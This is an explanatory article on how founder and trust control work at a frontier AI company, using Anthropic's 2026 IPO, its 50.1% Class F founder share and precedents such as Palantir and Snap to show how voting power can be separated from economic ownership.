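# Founder and Trust Control of a Frontier AI Company: Share Classes, Stewardship and Accountability

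## Shares, votes and boards: the background

Under founder control or trust control, the investors who supply most of a company's money do not choose its leaders. In founder control, a few founders hold enough votes to decide most shareholder ballots, even if they own only a small part of the company. In trust control, a trust or foundation with a stated mission picks some or all of the directors. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, combines the two. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust elects most of the board. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest such sale on record. Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and OpenAI, which also build advanced AI, each have founders or a foundation in a comparable position.

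### How an ordinary company works

Shareholders own a company but do not manage it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints a chief executive to run the business from day to day. The rules come mostly from the state where the company is incorporated. Anthropic, like many large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's charter (its founding legal document) provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a text for law students, describes this as perhaps the most important provision in corporate law because it gives the power of management to the board rather than the shareholders.

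A shareholder who dislikes the chief executive has no direct vote on whether to keep them and has to work through the directors. Shareholders have the most influence at the annual election of directors, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211*. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. By default, the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. If a board nominates seven candidates for seven seats and nobody runs against them, all seven can win however many shareholders withhold their votes. If the company misses the date set for its annual meeting by 30 days, or sets no date and lets 13 months pass, any shareholder may ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order a meeting.

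Shareholders can also remove a director before the term ends. Ordinarily, the holders of a majority of the votes can do this without giving a reason, but the Delaware Code makes exceptions, two of which are important for companies under founder or trust control. On a staggered board, where only some directors come up for election each year, shareholders can normally remove a director only for cause, which means something like serious misconduct. And where the charter lets one class of shares elect particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause. If a special class elects four of seven directors, for example, all the other shareholders voting together could replace the other three and still face a majority they did not choose.

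Besides electing directors, shareholders vote on only a few major decisions: mergers, changes to the charter, the sale of substantially all the company's assets, and its dissolution. Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes shareholder consent to major transactions as an addition to board approval. Shareholders can therefore generally block such a deal but cannot complete one without the board. The board and managers decide on budgets, products, hiring and, at an AI company, whether to train or release a model.

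Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. The law sometimes extends this duty to whoever controls the company. Shareholders enforce it by suing, usually after the disputed decision has been made. They can also vote on who sits on the board, which can change who makes later decisions.

### Votes and money

A share normally carries both voting rights, which are the power to vote on company matters, and economic rights, which are a claim on profits and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. One vote per share is only the default in Delaware, so a company's charter can set voting rights separately from economic rights.

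Anthropic's charter separates votes from economic rights in both directions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class A shares that the public can buy carry one vote each, while the Class N shares, which mainly go to business partners, have the same economic rights but no votes except where the law requires them. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reported that Amazon and Google hold Class N shares amounting to 14.7% and 13.7% of the company's stock. Together they own more than a quarter of the company but have no say in ordinary shareholder votes. The founders' special share carries a majority of the general vote but no claim on profits. The founders' financial stake is in ordinary shares, which The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) put at about 10% of the company.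 The gap between a controller's percentage of the votes and its percentage of the economic value is called the wedge, and here it is roughly 40 percentage points.

Outside investors have good reasons to want votes. A lender can sue for unpaid interest, but nobody promises a shareholder a dividend or a rising share price. A shareholder's remedy for bad managers is to help elect directors who will replace them. Votes also protect shareholders who don't use them, because a bidder who thinks a company is badly run can buy enough voting shares to install a new board, and knowing this gives managers a reason to perform.

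Investors also worry that insiders will enrich themselves. An insider with 10% of a company's economic rights might get the company to overpay by $100 million for a property that the insider owns. The insider would gain $100 million as the seller and lose $10 million as a shareholder, and the other shareholders would lose the remaining $90 million. The smaller the insider's economic stake, the more the insider gains from such a deal. Shareholders with enough votes can remove the directors who approved it, but otherwise they depend on the courts, on rules requiring independent approval, and on the insider's good character.

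Investors sometimes also press companies on matters other than money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* gave the example of Meta, where activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings. The company pushed back, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. It is hard to know whether shareholders with more power would have forced an earlier change, since many might have voted with management. Still, the example shows that a concern managers resist can become expensive for the owners.

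Founders see risks in the same powers. Shareholders can sell at any time, and some care more about the next few quarters than about a ten-year project. A chief executive whose board faces election every year may cut research to protect that year's profit. A takeover is worse for a founder, because the buyer can dismiss the founder and drop the company's original purpose. Staggered boards were once a popular defence, since a bidder needs more than one annual election to replace most of the directors. As KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* noted, most large American companies have moved this century to electing every director annually. This makes them more responsive to shareholders on matters such as executive pay and strategy.

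Founders usually argue that shareholders who give up influence get a more valuable company in the end. Anthropic has made a stronger claim. It warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", in the words that The Straits Times quoted from the filing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was blunter on the first day of trading, saying "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure", as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported. The usual argument can be tested against profits and share prices, but Anthropic's claim has to be tested against what the company does when safety costs it money, and a high share price is little evidence of that.

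The difficulty with any such protection is that it obstructs shareholders with sound complaints as well as impatient speculators. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its structure could obstruct an unwanted merger, a tender offer (a bid made directly to shareholders for their shares) or an attempt to vote out directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

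### Controllers and public benefit corporations

A controller is a person or group that can decide shareholder votes or choose most of the board. The Delaware Code defines a "controlling stockholder" more exactly, as someone who holds a majority of the votes for directors or has the right to get their own choices elected to a majority of board seats. A holder of a third of the votes can also qualify if they have managerial authority and the combination works like majority control. The test is based on power, so a controller need not own any particular part of the company's economic value.

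Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 362. Public benefit corporation defined* (2021), a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

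Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC follows ordinary corporate law except where the subchapter sets a different rule, and the ordinary rules on electing and removing directors still apply. If a PBC has only one class of ordinary shares, its shareholders could therefore replace a board that gave the public benefit more weight than they wanted. Preventing this requires a special class of shares or something equivalent.

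Anthropic's founders justify their special share as stewardship, meaning control that people hold to serve a mission, whatever their economic stake. The Straits Times quoted the company describing the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The word describes an intention that may or may not be enforceable.

### Anthropic's path to the stock market

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety and founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in February 2021, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The trust followed in 2023. Both the public purpose and the trust therefore existed before the company had any public shareholders. The company planned to issue the founders' special share at the listing, immediately before the sale closed.

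On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A registration statement contains the prospectus, the disclosure document that a company files before selling shares to the public. The public version followed on 26 October. The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explained that a company cannot sell its shares until the registration statement takes effect. Outsiders can therefore read how the company distributes power before deciding whether to buy. The SEC does not judge the merits of the investment, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the regulator has neither approved nor disapproved of the securities.

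The same cover describes the company's governance as "novel" and identifies Anthropic as a controlled company, a stock exchange category for firms where one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of the board. Controlled companies are exempt from some board rules, including the requirement that the committee that nominates directors consist of independent members. KSL reported that Anthropic is using this exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

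Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong, and on 18 November the company settled on 980 million shares at $83. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.1 trillion at that price, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar claims. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price.

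The sale grew again when the underwriters, the banks managing the offering, used their option to take extra shares, which Anthropic announced on 20 November. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) gave the final figures, which included a separate private sale to seven technology companies.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount raised | Votes |
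| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public offering at pricing | 980 million Class A | $81.3 billion | One per share |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million Class A | $12.2 billion | One per share |
| Private sale | 313 million Class N | $26.0 billion | Generally none |
| Total | 1.44 billion | $119.5 billion | |

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had set the previous IPO record in June with $75 billion, or $85.7 billion after the underwriters' option, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Anthropic received nearly all the money from its own offering, while its founders sold about 23.6 million of their shares for roughly $2 billion. Google and Nvidia each put $10 billion into the private sale, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reported, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker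 TSMC supplied the rest. Several of these buyers also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, so they may have influence as suppliers that they lack as shareholders.

The public offering was a little under 9% of Anthropic's stock, based on the total of about 13 billion shares implied by Asianet Newsable's figures for Amazon. A larger offering would not have given public shareholders control, because all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that buyers of these shares cannot swing a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote", as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

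### Who can remove the people in charge?

If investors cannot remove the people in charge of a frontier AI company, there is little precedent for who else can, or how. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counted only three for-profit companies that have ever had guardians of a mission with power to override investors: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that one of the three arrangements had failed spectacularly and another had already broken down once.

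Anthropic's board can still dismiss the chief executive, but the power to choose the board has moved away from the investors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to act through the directors it elects, and replace them if they refused. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if enough of the company's employees side with them.

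## How share classes keep founders in control

Founders who keep control of a public company usually do it through a dual-class structure, in which the company has two or more classes of stock with different voting rights and insiders hold the class with most of the votes. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) found that about 10% of companies listing in the United States had such a structure in 2000 and about 35% did in 2025. Recent adopters are mostly venture-backed technology companies led by their founders. The terms vary considerably, and they determine how much of the company a founder must keep owning to stay in control.

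### The arithmetic of extra votes

Suppose insiders own a fraction *a* of a company's equity, all of it in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else holds shares with one vote. For every share in the company, insiders then have *ka* votes and the others have 1 − *a*. The insiders' part of the total vote is

*ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*)

Suppose founders hold a fraction *a* of a company's shares, and each of their shares carries *k* votes while every other share carries one. They have a majority when *ka* is larger than 1 − *a*, or equivalently when *a* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, the usual American ratio, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) illustrates the ten-vote case with a company of 1,000 shares, in which a controller with 91 ten-vote shares has 910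 votes and the other shareholders have 909.

| Votes per insider share | Stake above which insiders have a majority | Wedge at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | None |
| 2 | 33.3% | 17 points |
| 4 | 20% | 30 points |
| 10 | 9.1% | 41 points |
| 20 | 4.8% | 45 points |
| 70 | 1.4% | 49 points |

American exchanges set no upper limit on the ratio of votes between insider and public shares. Lyft and Pinterest listed with twenty votes per insider share, and the games company Zynga gave its founder seventy votes per share. In 2017 Bebchuk and Kastiel collected the charters of 122 dual-class companies whose controllers had a secure majority. Over 80% of those controllers could have cut their stake below 10% and stayed in control, and over 30% could have gone below 5%.

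The wedge between a founder's share of the votes and share of the company can be misleading on its own. With ten-vote shares, it is widest, at 52 points, when the founder owns about 24% of the company and has 76% of the votes. A founder who sells down to 9.1% has a narrower wedge of 41 points, but much less money at risk.

### How control wears away

Supervoting shares, which carry extra votes, do not protect control indefinitely. If a founder holds 15 of a company's 100 shares, and those 15 carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 150 of 235 votes, or 64%. If the company then raises money by selling 50 new one-vote shares, the founder's voting power falls to 53%. Selling another 20 lowers it to 49%, so the founder loses the majority without selling any shares. This is a serious prospect at an AI developer, which needs a lot of capital.

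Selling shares reduces a founder's control even faster, because each share sold takes ten votes with it. Most charters limit this loss by converting supervoting shares into ordinary ones when they are transferred. In an example from Bebchuk and Kastiel, a founder owns 40 of 100 shares and has 400 of the 460 votes, or 87%. If the founder sold half of those shares and the buyers kept ten votes per share, the founder would have 43% of the votes. With conversion, the 20 sold shares carry only 20 votes, so the total falls to 280 and the founder has 71%.

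Conversion favours whichever insider sells last, even though it looks like a concession to the public because it removes extra votes. Suppose a founder and a venture capital fund each own 10 ten-vote shares in a company with 100 shares, and the rest carry one vote each. The founder has 36% of the votes. When the fund sells out, as such funds normally do within a few years of a listing, its shares convert to one vote each and the founder's portion of the votes rises to 53% without the founder buying anything. Largely in this way, the votes held by Google's founders rose from 38.5% in 2004 to more than 54% in 2015, while their equity stake fell from 28% to 12.9%.

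A founder who relies on ten-vote shares alone has to keep about a tenth of the company to stay in control. Founders who want to own less need a different kind of share.

### Non-voting shares: Snap

If public shareholders have no votes, a company can issue them any number of shares without reducing the founders' voting majority. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, sold non-voting shares to the public when it listed in March 2017. Its founders, Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy, held shares with ten votes each, and earlier investors held shares with one. Immediately after the listing, the two founders had 89% of the votes and about 36% of the equity.

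The founders could also sell most of that 36%. Before the listing, Snap gave every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they already had, so each founder could sell half his holding without giving up a vote. The charter authorised three billion non-voting shares, and Snap had issued only about 519 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that if Snap distributed as many of the rest as it could as further dividends, each founder could reduce his stake to about 1.4% of the equity. Together they would then own 2.8% of Snap and still outvote everyone else, a possibility that Snap's offering documents did not mention.

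Investors sued, alleging a scheme to give Snap's founders perpetual control. A Delaware court approved a settlement in February 2024, and Snap agreed to add an independent director (Bloomberg Law, *Snap Will Add Independent Director to Settle Investor Claims*, 2024). The shareholders' lawyers received $4.5 million of the $6.6 million they had asked for (Pappas, *Chancery Approves Snap Inc. Deal, Trims Fee Award By $2M*, 2024).

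### Votes fixed as a percentage: Palantir

A charter can also assign insiders a percentage of the total vote instead of a number of votes per share. Ford's charter gives the Ford family 40% of the vote, which stayed the same as the family's share of the equity fell from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015. The Roberts family has a third of the votes at the cable company Comcast with less than 1% of the equity. Bebchuk and Kastiel found some form of this "hardwiring" at a quarter of their 122 companies, though nearly all of those fixed the number of directors that the controller elects. At The New York Times Company, for example, the controlling family elects 70% of the board.

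The closest precedent for Anthropic is Palantir, a data analysis company that listed on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2020 after creating a Class F share for three of its founders, Alexander Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel. According to the parties' summary in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Class Action*, a committee of four independent directors negotiated the structure with the founders in the summer of 2020. Shareholders other than the founders then approved it by a majority of their votes in each class. Each founder put 335,000 ten-vote shares into a trust and received the same number of Class F shares, 1,005,000 in all.

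A Class F share has no set number of votes. For each ballot, Palantir calculates how many votes the founders need to reach 49.999999% of the total, subtracts the votes they have from their other shares, and assigns the difference to Class F. This gives the founders almost as many votes as all other shareholders combined. If their other shares already carry more than 49.999999% of the votes, Class F gets none.

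According to Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the founders and their affiliates had 1,016,238,156 votes from their ordinary and ten-vote shares for the June 2026 annual meeting, and the other shareholders had 2,282,041,040. Without Class F, the founders and their affiliates would have had 31% of the total. The formula therefore assigned the Class F shares 1,265,802,792 votes, or about 1,260 each. The founders, with about 7.1% of the shares, then had 92 fewer votes than everyone else combined.

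The missing 92 votes hardly matter in practice. In director elections the formula counts all outstanding shares, so the founders outvote the other shareholders once a few of them don't vote. On most other questions it counts only the shares present at the meeting, and the founders would lose if everyone else opposed them. The charter requires 55% of all votes for mergers and similar deals that change who controls the company. The founders need about a tenth of the other shareholders' votes to pass such a deal, and the other shareholders cannot pass one without the founders.

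The three founders decide by majority. Before each meeting they send written instructions to the trustee, a bank with no discretion, and if at least two of them agree, the trustee votes all the Class F shares accordingly. A separate voting agreement requires most of their other shares to be voted the same way. If no two agree, the trustee withholds the votes in a director election and in effect votes no on nearly everything else. Thiel has kept some shares out of the voting agreement, with the consent of the other two, and can vote them as he likes. Those shares carried just under 2% of the votes in 2026.

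The arrangement lasts only while the founders in the agreement, with certain affiliates, together own at least 100 million shares or similar securities. They had about 502 million in August 2020, so they could sell four-fifths of their holdings without ending it. If they fall below the minimum, each Class F share drops to ten votes, a negligible part of the total. But the minimum falls when a founder leaves the agreement or dies. Palantir's *Description of Capital Stock* puts the reduction at about 57 million for Karp, 31 million for Thiel and 12 million for Cohen. If Cohen were the last founder in the agreement, he could direct 49.999999% of the votes with roughly 12 million shares, about half of one percent of the company. The founders also keep their votes if they resign or the company dismisses them.

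A shareholder who had bought stock on the first day of trading sued in March 2021, arguing that the Class F shares were invalid under Delaware law and asking the court to strike them from the charter. His lawyers complained that the structure "untethered" the founders' votes from their ownership, according to Saxena White's *Palantir Technologies Inc. 2021*. Both sides argued the legal question in October 2021 but settled before the judge ruled on it. Under the settlement, most deals worth $50 million or more between Palantir and a founder need approval from an independent board committee or two-thirds of shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thiel, Palantir Co-Founders Settle ‘Emperor for Life’ Stock Suit* (2022). The court approved the settlement in September 2022. The founders kept their voting formula, shareholders received no money, the lawyers received $5.5 million, and the company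 promised not to weaken the new terms for five years, until September 2027. Because the case ended without a ruling, it is weak authority for defending or attacking a similar share class.

Palantir's Class F shares keep its founders' voting power the same regardless of how much stock they own, provided they hold a minimum stake. Founders with ordinary supervoting shares lose votes when they sell, and lose control if they sell enough. Suppose Palantir's founders had converted 10 million of their ten-vote shares into ordinary ones and sold them before the 2026 meeting. Without Class F, their voting power would have fallen from 31% to under 29%. With it, the formula would have raised the votes on each Class F share from about 1,260 to about 1,369, keeping the founders at 49.999999%. Issuing new shares does not change their voting power either, nor does buying more, because any votes the founders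 buy are subtracted from the Class F total.

The Information reported Anthropic's plan under the headline *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new share issues cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% voting control, which lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days.

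### Sunsets

A sunset is a charter rule that ends special voting rights after a set time or event, usually by turning supervoting shares into ordinary ones. Institutional investors have mostly asked for time limits. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors petitioned American exchanges to require them, and the asset manager BlackRock also said that unequal voting should be temporary. The case for time limits, which Bebchuk and Kastiel had made earlier, is that a founder's special abilities matter most when a company is young, while the drawbacks of a leader who can't be removed grow over time. A ten-year limit is easy to enforce, but it does nothing about a founder who fails in the second year or sells nearly all their shares in the third. It can also remove a founder who is still the best person for the job.

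Ownership sunsets are meant to deal with founders who sell. They take effect when the controller's stake falls below a set level, which is usually too low to matter. Of Bebchuk and Kastiel's 122 companies, 69 had no such rule, and 41 of the other 53 set the trigger at 10% of the equity or less. A founder with ten-vote shares loses the majority of votes at 9.1% anyway. Snap's sunset applies when a founder's ten-vote shares fall below 30% of the number he held at the listing, so he can sell any number of non-voting shares without triggering it. Palantir's minimum is a fixed number of shares, which becomes a smaller percentage of the total whenever the company issues more. In April 2026 it was about 4% of the shares outstanding. Ownership sunsets also don't end the control of a founder who keeps a large stake but runs the company badly.

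A departure sunset takes effect when the founder stops working for the company. Palantir allows a former executive to keep choosing the board, which a departure sunset would prevent. But the founder largely decides when to leave, since the directors who could dismiss the founder owe their seats to the founder's votes. The sunset also gives founders a reason not to retire, because they would lose power if they did.

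When a founder dies, supervoting power often passes to someone else instead of ending. More than 65% of the 122 companies automatically convert supervoting shares when the owner transfers them, but 96% of those exempt transfers to the controller's family, estate or trust. Heirs can therefore inherit the votes unless another sunset provision prevents it. At Palantir, a founder's death concentrates power in the surviving founders. Even a conversion rule with no exemptions could leave someone who founded a company at 25 in control for 50 years.

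At Nike and several other companies, the sunset clause, when triggered, removes the controller's special right to elect directors but leaves unequal voting rights in place. A controller with a majority of the votes can also change the terms after listing, as Google's founders did in 2012 when they used their own votes to approve a new class of non-voting shares.

### Why a shrinking stake worsens incentives

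A controller with a smaller stake has a stronger temptation to profit at the company's expense, and Bebchuk and Kastiel express this as an inequality. Suppose a controller owns a fraction *a* of the equity, and a decision would reduce the company's value by *L* but give the controller a private benefit worth *B*. The controller bears *aL* of the loss, and so gains from the decision whenever *aL* is less than *B*, or equivalently whenever *L* is less than *B*/*a*.

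Suppose a founder can push through a project that will destroy $1 billion of the company's value but is worth $100 million to the founder personally. A founder with 25% of the equity would lose $250 million as a shareholder and should turn it down. A founder with 5% would lose only $50 million as a shareholder and come out $50 million ahead, while the other shareholders would lose $950 million.

The effect grows faster as the stake falls. For the same $100 million benefit, a drop in the founder's stake from 30% to 25% raises the largest company loss the founder will tolerate from $333 million to $400 million. A drop from 10% to 5% raises it from $1 billion to $2 billion.

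Bebchuk and Kastiel's examples of non-cash benefits include staying on as chief executive when someone else would do better, buying other companies for the prestige of running something bigger, and choosing a strategy because it moves the world in a direction the controller favours. Another is refusing to sell the company. A founder who would lose $100 million of private benefits in a takeover receives only part of any premium the buyer pays, so to break even they need a premium for the whole company of $400 million if they own 25% of it, or $2 billion if they own 5%.

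Ordinary companies have one of two protections against this. If ownership is dispersed, shareholders or a bidder can replace the managers, who may own very little. If one person owns most of the equity, nobody can replace that person, but they bear most of any loss. Neither protection applies to a controller with a small stake, because nobody can replace the controller and other shareholders bear most of any loss.

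The argument is sound as far as it goes, but I would not apply it to every decision equally.

Courts scrutinise deals in which a controller sells something to the company, but they mostly leave strategy and the choice of chief executive alone. That scrutiny may be weakening. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue in *Controllers Unbound* that Delaware's recent relaxation of its limits on controllers will increase controllers' private benefits, at an even larger cost to public investors. At a company worth $1 trillion, a mistake that wipes out a tenth of the value costs a 5% owner $5 billion, and few private benefits are worth that much in money. The risk that private benefits will outweigh a founder's share of the loss is therefore most worrying when the loss is smaller, or when the founder does not measure the benefits in money.

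Another objection, from Adams and Ferreira, is that separating votes from equity can make a controller easier to replace. In a company with one class of shares, a founder who hands over control must sell a large block of equity. The founder knows more than the buyer about what that equity is worth and may hold out for too high a price, so a sale that would benefit both sides can fail. If fewer shares carry control, the two sides have less equity to agree a price for. Adams and Ferreira also found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others. But the theory applies only if a buyer can acquire the votes along with the shares. Where supervoting shares convert on sale, the buyer does not get the extra votes, and Palantir's founders cannot transfer their Class F shares at all.

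For a founder who holds control to serve a mission, the private benefit of control may be the mission itself. If the founder owns only a small stake, giving up profit for safety costs them little, which is what defenders of stewardship want. But it costs them just as little when they have misjudged what safety requires. In both cases outside shareholders bear nearly all the cost, and they cannot vote the founder out.

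## Anthropic's founder company and its 50.1% share

Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's commentary, compared the seven drafts of the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its listing. In the first, the trust that elects most of the board held control, and the founders had no special votes. A later draft added the Class F share, which gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote.

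In late September 2026 the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*. By 26 October the share was on the cover of the public filing. Shareholders of Delaware companies vote on charter changes, so the existing holders must have agreed before the listing in November. The strength of that consent depends on who voted. At Palantir, the other shareholders approved the founders' special share by a separate majority in each class, which is stronger evidence of consent than a vote that includes the founders' own shares. Existing investors also had a reason to agree whatever they thought of the terms, because a dispute over control could have delayed a listing that would let them sell.

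The investors who bought in November had no vote on the matter and could only decline to buy. Few seem to have been put off. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that orders came to nearly seven times the number of shares available. Legal 500 advises other founders to do the same and write control into the charter before going public. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to add such control seven years after listing and ended up in court.

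### How one share carries half the votes

Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders organised, holds the only Class F share. The share has no claim on profits or sale proceeds. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it carries 50.1% of the total voting power on matters put to shareholders generally. The Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, at one vote each. If there are *A* Class A shares, the number of votes on the Class F share is therefore

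*A* × 50.1 / 49.9, or about 1.004*A*

The founders' disclosed holdings imply roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares after the offering, so the Class F share has slightly more than 7.5 billion votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explained that the company recalculates this number for each ballot, on the date that determines who can vote. When the underwriters took their extra 147 million shares, which Anthropic (2026) confirmed on 20 November, public investors gained 147 million votes and the Class F share gained about 147.6 million.

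Anthropic's founders get 50.1% of the vote in addition to any votes their own shares carry, so they can win an ordinary ballot even if every other shareholder votes against them. Palantir's founders would lose such a ballot, because its formula raises their share of the vote only to just under half, including the votes from their other shares.

### Who votes the share

Founder LLC has seven members. Financial Express listed their jobs and the Class A shares each would have after selling about 3.4 million in the offering. The figures include some options and stock awards.

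| Member | Job at Anthropic | Class A shares after the offering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 241.9 million |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | 238.0 million |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 240.8 million |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 238.9 million |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 239.0 million |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 240.0 million |
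| Christopher Olah | Head of interpretability research | 239.5 million |

An eighth person, Benjamin Mann, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder. Protos pointed out that he is not a member of the founder company and has no part in its 50.1% share.

Each continuing founder has one vote inside the LLC, however many Anthropic shares they own. A majority decides how to vote the Class F share, though some decisions need a higher threshold. The chief executive's vote counts the same as anyone else's. As founders leave, the number needed for a majority falls:

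| Continuing founders | Votes needed to direct the share |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

If all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, one side must win. They can deadlock if someone abstains, if an even number of founders remain, or if the decision needs more than a simple majority. In a deadlock, the Class F votes generally follow the split among the Class A votes cast, provided enough shares take part. If Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes split the same way, and the proposal passes just as it would have without the founders' share.

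A Legal 500 writer admitted he would not have thought of letting the public break a tie among the founders. At Palantir, a proposal usually fails if the founders disagree. Anthropic's rule gives its founders a reason to settle their differences, because outside investors may care more about profit than any of the founders do. It also gives some leverage to founders who lack a majority. If six founders remain, three can send a question to the other shareholders by refusing to agree with the rest.

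### The founders' own shares and the 80% pledge

Each founder's own holding is about 3.2% of the Class A shares. Because Class A carries only 49.9% of the general vote, that comes to about 1.6% of the total. The rules for the Class F share do not require the founders to vote their own shares the same way, so a founder who loses the argument inside the LLC can still vote 1.6% against the result. The arithmetic makes that a gesture:

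| Who votes together | Class F | Own shares | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven founders | 50.1% | 11.2% | 61.3% |
| All seven, after giving away 80% of their shares | 50.1% | 2.2% | 52.3% |
| Four of the seven, opposed by the other three | 50.1% | 6.4% | 56.5% |
| Two founders, if only three remain | 50.1% | 3.2% | 53.3% |

The second row refers to the founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth. *'Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth': Anthropic founders seek control* (Dina, 2026) set this promise beside their request for voting control. The Straits Times described the promise as a pledge of 80% of their equity to charity. The 52.3% figure applies if the recipients hold the donated shares and vote them independently, but they might not. Dario Amodei already has irrevocable proxies (permanent authority to vote) over 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, charitable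 accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. If the founders kept the votes on everything they gave away, their share of the vote would stay at about 61%.

The pledge would greatly reduce the founders' financial stake but barely change their power. Together they own about 13% of the outstanding stock, or about 9% counting everyone's options and similar claims. Giving away four-fifths would cut the 13% to about 2.5%. The gap between their votes and their economic stake would widen only from about 48 percentage points to 50.

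That could matter because, by Bebchuk and Kastiel's inequality, a controller with a smaller stake will tolerate a larger company loss for the same private benefit. Founder LLC's members vote individually, so the relevant stake is each member's own, about 1.8% of the company. A founder with that stake would tolerate a company loss of up to about $5.6 billion for a private benefit worth $100 million. After the donation, the limit would be about $28 billion. However, the calculation leaves out the donated shares, and a founder who cares about what a charity can do with the money would still mind if those shares lost value.

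Defenders of the founders can reasonably cite the pledge as evidence that personal wealth is not their main aim, but the founders would still have a financial interest after fulfilling it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. At that price, each founder's holding was worth about $21 billion, and the fifth they would keep was worth more than $4 billion. Their control also does not depend on keeping the promise, because the Class F share carries the same votes whether or not they give anything away.

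### What the share decides

The Class F share carries votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose, proposals from other shareholders, and mergers that need a shareholder vote. For example, an investor who wanted Anthropic to publish more about a particular risk could put a proposal on the ballot, but it would fail if four founders opposed it.

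A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share that the founders do not own would have about 39% of the general vote. If the bidder also bought the founders' Class A shares, it would have 49.9% and would still lose to Founder LLC.

The 50.1% share gives the founders no say in electing the trust's directors, who form a majority of the board, and does not let them run the company by shareholder vote. They manage Anthropic because the board appointed them as executives, and the board can remove them from those jobs. Overruling the trust requires the support of employees, who have a separate class of shares for that purpose.

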